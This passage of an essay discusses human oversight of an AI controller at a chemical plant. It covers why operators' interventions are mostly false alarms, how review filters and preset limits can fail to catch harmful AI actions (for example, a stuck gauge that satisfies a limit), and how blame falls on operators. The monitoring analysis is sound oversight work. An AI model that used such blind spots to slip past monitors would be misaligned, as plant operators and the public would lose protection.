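Good training can't remove a difficulty that comes from the rarity of harmful actions. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the AI's actions is harmful. The operator catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones, which would be impressive at 3 a.m. Over 100,000 actions, the results are:

| | Harmful actions | Good actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stops the action | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 |
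| Operator lets it continue | 20 | 97,902 | 97,922 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,078 interventions (3.8%) are right. If the AI acts once a minute, the operator intervenes about 15 times in a 12-hour shift and is right roughly once every two shifts.

The chance that an operator's first 20 interventions are all unnecessary is about 46% (0.9615²⁰), while leaving the AI alone is right 99.98% of the time. An operator who learns from these results will learn to wait, and colleagues or managers may encourage this.

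Waiting for more evidence makes each intervention more likely to be right, but it also means the operator misses more harmful actions. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person decides how much evidence to require before acting. In the standard model, the operator's suspicion follows one bell curve for good actions and another, centered higher, for harmful ones. An operator who catches 80% of harmful actions would catch only about 30% if they required enough evidence for half of their interventions to be right.

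Intervening can be worthwhile even when most interventions are unnecessary. If an unnecessary stop costs $1,000 and a harmful action costs $100,000, the operator wastes about $2 million over the 100,000 actions and prevents $8 million in losses. A manager who judged this operator by the share of interventions that were right would penalize good work. It makes more sense to compare the cost of the stops with the losses they prevent, and to tell operators in advance that most of their stops will be unnecessary.

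Software can raise the share of interventions that are right by choosing which actions the operator reviews. Suppose a filter flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of good ones, and the operator judges only those, as accurately as before. The filter sends the operator 95 harmful actions and 999 good ones. The operator stops 76 of the harmful ones and about 20 of the good ones, so 79% of interventions are now right. However, nobody reviews the 5 harmful actions the filter misses. The calculation assumes that the filter and the operator make unrelated mistakes, which won't be true if both rely on the stuck gauge.

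Counting single actions has another weakness, because an operator who judged each action correctly on its own could still miss a harmful sequence, like those that overfilled the stripper in Alhazmi's simulation.

### Oversight by setting limits

These problems support the view that people should stop judging single actions and oversee the conditions under which the AI may act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this being "over the loop", where people set objectives and review overall performance. On the column, it might involve:

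- limits on how far and how fast the AI may move each valve
- operating modes, such as autonomous mode in steady running but advisory mode during start-up
- approvals for a retrained policy or a wider limit
- a weekly review of what the AI did and how well its predictions matched the results.

People can think these decisions through during the day and consult colleagues. An engineer can spend a day on a limit that then applies to 720 moves every shift. The framework by Gaube and colleagues includes such work in a layer for systemic oversight, where developers look at the system's behaviour over time and redesign or retrain it. Another layer covers compliance. They add that real-time human oversight may not be feasible when many AI agents interact, so such systems may need guardrails designed beforehand by people.

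The obvious objection to relying on limits is that nobody is watching when they prove wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers of flexible AI agents can't list every possible sequence of actions and failure in advance, so people have to assess the agents while they run. This argument is weaker for a controller that moves two valves, because engineers can test far more of what it might do. But a stuck gauge would defeat even a simple limit, because a constant reading of 50% satisfies a rule that keeps the level between 30% and 70%, whatever the real level is.

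Periodic review comes too late for a fault that develops within hours. The EDPS makes the same point about checking samples of automated decisions, since the harm may already have happened by then. A weekly review could catch the slow leak that took 80 days to close a tank's outlet valve, but not a column that floods in eight hours.

The plant therefore still needs someone on shift, but with a different job. The operator could watch whether the assumptions behind the limits still hold, rather than follow each of the AI's moves. For example, the two level gauges should agree, the liquid entering should match the liquid leaving, and the feed should be within the range that the AI trained on. As Bainbridge argued, a computer should do the routine checking, leaving the operator to investigate its alarms and look for assumptions that nobody wrote down.

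An operator should be able to tighten a limit or switch to advisory mode immediately, but widening a limit should require a second person and a review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends combining kinds of oversight according to the stakes. For the column, that probably means setting limits for routine moves, having a person on shift watch for signs that the limits are wrong, and requiring approval for each of the few actions that would be hard to undo.

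### Who takes the blame?

If the column floods at 9 a.m., investigators will find that the night operator's name was on the rota and that nobody pressed the stop button. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

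Her main industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At 4 a.m., maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

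Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she also looks at what others had done. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. Someone had left valves on the backup supply closed two days earlier, and no control room display showed it. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks but chose not to shut down the reactor.

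The four conditions help to divide responsibility more fairly. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If the screen showed no flow balance, the night operator may have lacked the access, and so wasn't responsible for missing the stuck gauge. The engineers who designed the screen and the managers who approved the staffing might have met all three conditions. (Legal responsibility can be different, as Sterz and colleagues caution.)

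The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is a less clear case. According to EDPS, the test car's safety driver had been watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian. The driver could have looked at the road, but distraction is a foreseeable result of paying someone to watch a car drive itself, and investigators found that Uber's system did too little to detect and limit it.

One reasonable argument for naming a responsible human is that otherwise everyone can assume somebody else is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. A company that has to name someone also has to find a person willing to accept the role, and that person has a strong motive to ask for better displays, more staff or a second gauge.

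Naming a responsible person keeps a company careful only if that person can refuse and the company bears the consequences too. A plant manager can order a new gauge or delay the installation of an AI controller, but a night operator usually can't. The company should therefore make a senior manager responsible for the limits, the displays, the staffing and the drill results, and hold the operator responsible only for responding to problems they could see and had the means to correct. If the column floods, investigators should first check whether the screen showed the missing liquid, and only then ask why nobody pressed the button.
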